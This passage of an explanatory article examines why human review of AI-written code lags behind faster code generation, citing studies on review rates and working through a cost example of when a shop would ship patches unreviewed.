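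The shop could save its reviewers' time by having them read only risky patches. If 30 of the 62 daily patches changed only wording and colours, six reviewers could easily read the other 32. In their study, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. An engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said one company began requiring senior staff to approve all AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Neither study measured whether rules like these reduce failures. Sorting patches by risk also requires judgment, since a change to the address form may look harmless and still cause the double delivery charge.

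*On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects had received no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may have only one active maintainer, so the figure doesn't show that people chose to skip review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, but the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request, which may mean reviewers were reading less carefully.

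That decline conflicts with Chen and Stratton's results. Their November figures imply that comments per line rose by roughly 30%, because comments per pull request grew much faster than the amount of code in each one. The two studies cover different groups of projects, and the firms that pay to measure their engineering work may review it more carefully.

### Why a company might release unchecked work

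*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026) argues that the cost of automating work keeps falling, but the cost of having people check the results doesn't fall with it. The paper predicts that companies will therefore deploy more and more work that nobody has verified, because doing so is profitable for them.

For example, suppose a small improvement to the shop is worth $40, and 5% of such patches contain a fault that costs the shop $500, an average loss of $25 per patch. The patch wasn't worth writing when it took $100 of a programmer's time. An agent can now write it for $1. A human review costs $50 and catches 70% of faults, which reduces the average loss to $7.50.

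| | With human review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the improvement | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| Writing the patch | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Review | −$50.00 | – |
| Average loss from faults | −$7.50 | −$25.00 |
| Result for the shop | −$18.50 | +$14.00 |

The shop earns the most by releasing the patch unreviewed. If each fault also costs customers $500, the shop still gains $14 per patch, but the shop and its customers together lose $11. Cheap generation has made it worthwhile to write many small changes that don't justify the cost of a review, though review is no less useful here than before.

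This result depends on review staying expensive. If a test suite caught the same faults for $5 per patch, the shop would gain $26.50 by using it, so it would no longer skip the check. Automated checkers can therefore reverse the prediction wherever someone can write down what the output must do.

Who pays for the faults also matters. If the shop had to compensate its customers, it would lose $11 by releasing the unreviewed patch, so it wouldn't do so. If the shop could detect and undo a bad patch within minutes, a fault might cost very little, and releasing the patch unreviewed would then be sensible for everyone.

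The evidence for the prediction is mixed so far. The company that He and colleagues studied released many more changes without human review, although an AI tool checked most of its changes. The typical firm in Chen and Stratton's study instead put more labour into review.

### Is slow review only temporary?

Firms may not have adjusted to AI yet. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan summary of the study by Demirer and colleagues, Eastwood attributes the bottleneck partly to workflows that companies designed before they had AI. If so, firms can remove much of it by reorganising and hiring differently.

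Jellyfish offered similar explanations for an early version of Chen and Stratton's results. Firms may have used AI mostly for low-risk maintenance, or spent the time it saved on better testing, and neither would quickly produce new features. Jellyfish sells software for managing engineering teams, so it benefits if people believe better management will help, but its explanations are reasonable.

The company with the doubling target is the best evidence for this view. It rebuilt its review process within a year and merged far more changes without an obvious loss of quality. The rise in completed work between Chen and Stratton's two versions also fits this view, if it reflects firms learning to use agents.

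Other evidence suggests that reorganisation won't be enough. At the same company, changes that people reviewed carefully still took longer than before. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as her team's main bottlenecks. Her team builds a coding agent, so outdated habits probably don't explain all of the delay. A senior engineer quoted in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* expects the bottleneck to move whenever a firm speeds up one stage, so faster review might only expose a delay in testing or in deciding what to build.

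Better AI-written code could also reduce the need for review. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton think this could remove much of the bottleneck, but their October data didn't yet show it happening.

They also projected software output to 2031. In their model, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These results aren't forecasts of what firms will do, but they give managers a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff warns that managers could mistake skipped reviews for faster ones, because both shorten the time to approval.
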